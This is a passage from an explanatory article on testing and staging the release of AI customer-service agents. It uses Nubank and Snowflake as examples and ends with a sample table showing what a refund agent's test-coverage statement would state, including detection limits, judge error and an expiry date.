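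Nubank's release of its Card Delivery agent is a documented example. Gupta and colleagues first used automated judges to screen out weak versions. Four of the judges agreed with human labels 73% to 89% of the time. The team then launched ten variants to 1% of traffic each before expanding them. The best variant raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of requests resolved without a person by 29 points, but from a low baseline, since the original agent could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff.

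The variants that did better in offline tests also tended to satisfy more customers. This is good evidence that the tests predict common problems, but weak evidence that they predict rare ones, because a failure in one conversation in 10,000 would barely change an average satisfaction score.

Live feedback is slow even for common problems. In *Simulation-Maxxing*, a talk about Nubank's process, Rajpal and Gupta (2026) describe customer feedback as sparse and noisy. They explain that the bank now screens changes with simulated customers before choosing one for a live trial. They report that comparing 12 open-source models this way saved six weeks of live experiments, though live trials of the selected models were still running at the time.

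A company can also stage a release by type of user. Snowflake's *From Pilot to 6,000 Users* (2026) describes an internal assistant for sales and marketing staff that launched in mid-2025. The company first designed it for three of more than 15 roles and added others later. Those three roles made up about half of the intended 6,000 users. By the end of the year, the assistant had answered more than 330,000 questions. If someone had checked every answer and found no instance of a particular serious failure, that would have put the failure's rate below about one in 110,000.

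### What a coverage statement should contain

"The agent passed all 3,700 tests" gives a manager almost no basis for a decision. With no accepted standard to refer to, a team has to state what its own tests can and can't support. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends that such a claim also include an expiry date and the changes that would void it. The shop's statement might read:

| Item | Refund agent |
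|---|---|
| Data source and exclusions | 5,000 of the old agent's sessions from June; no sessions with attachments and no business customers |
| Independent runs | 3,700, each based on a different customer: 3,000 routine, 600 unusual, 100 exceptions |
| Situations tested | Card, voucher and split payments; one and two currencies; payment timeouts. Not tested: customers who return in a new session |
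| Unseen share | 1% of use, with a range of 0.6% to 1.4% if customers and the agent's choices stay similar |
| Judge error | Caught 45 of 50 planted failures, so it may catch as few as 80%; staff checked every flag |
| Lowest rate the tests could detect | 1 in 800 routine sessions, 1 in 160 unusual ones, 1 in 27 exceptions |
| Overall bound | 1.3% of sessions, including 1 point for unseen situations |
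| Expiry | After 90 days, or after any change to the model, tools, permissions or refund policy |

Each detection limit is the failure rate at which the tests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, assuming the judge catches 80% of failures. The shop handles about 1,000 exceptions a day, so a failure just below the limit for exceptions could affect about 37 customers a day. If the judge is worse than the planted failures suggest, that failure could still have a reasonable chance of going undetected in all 100 tests.
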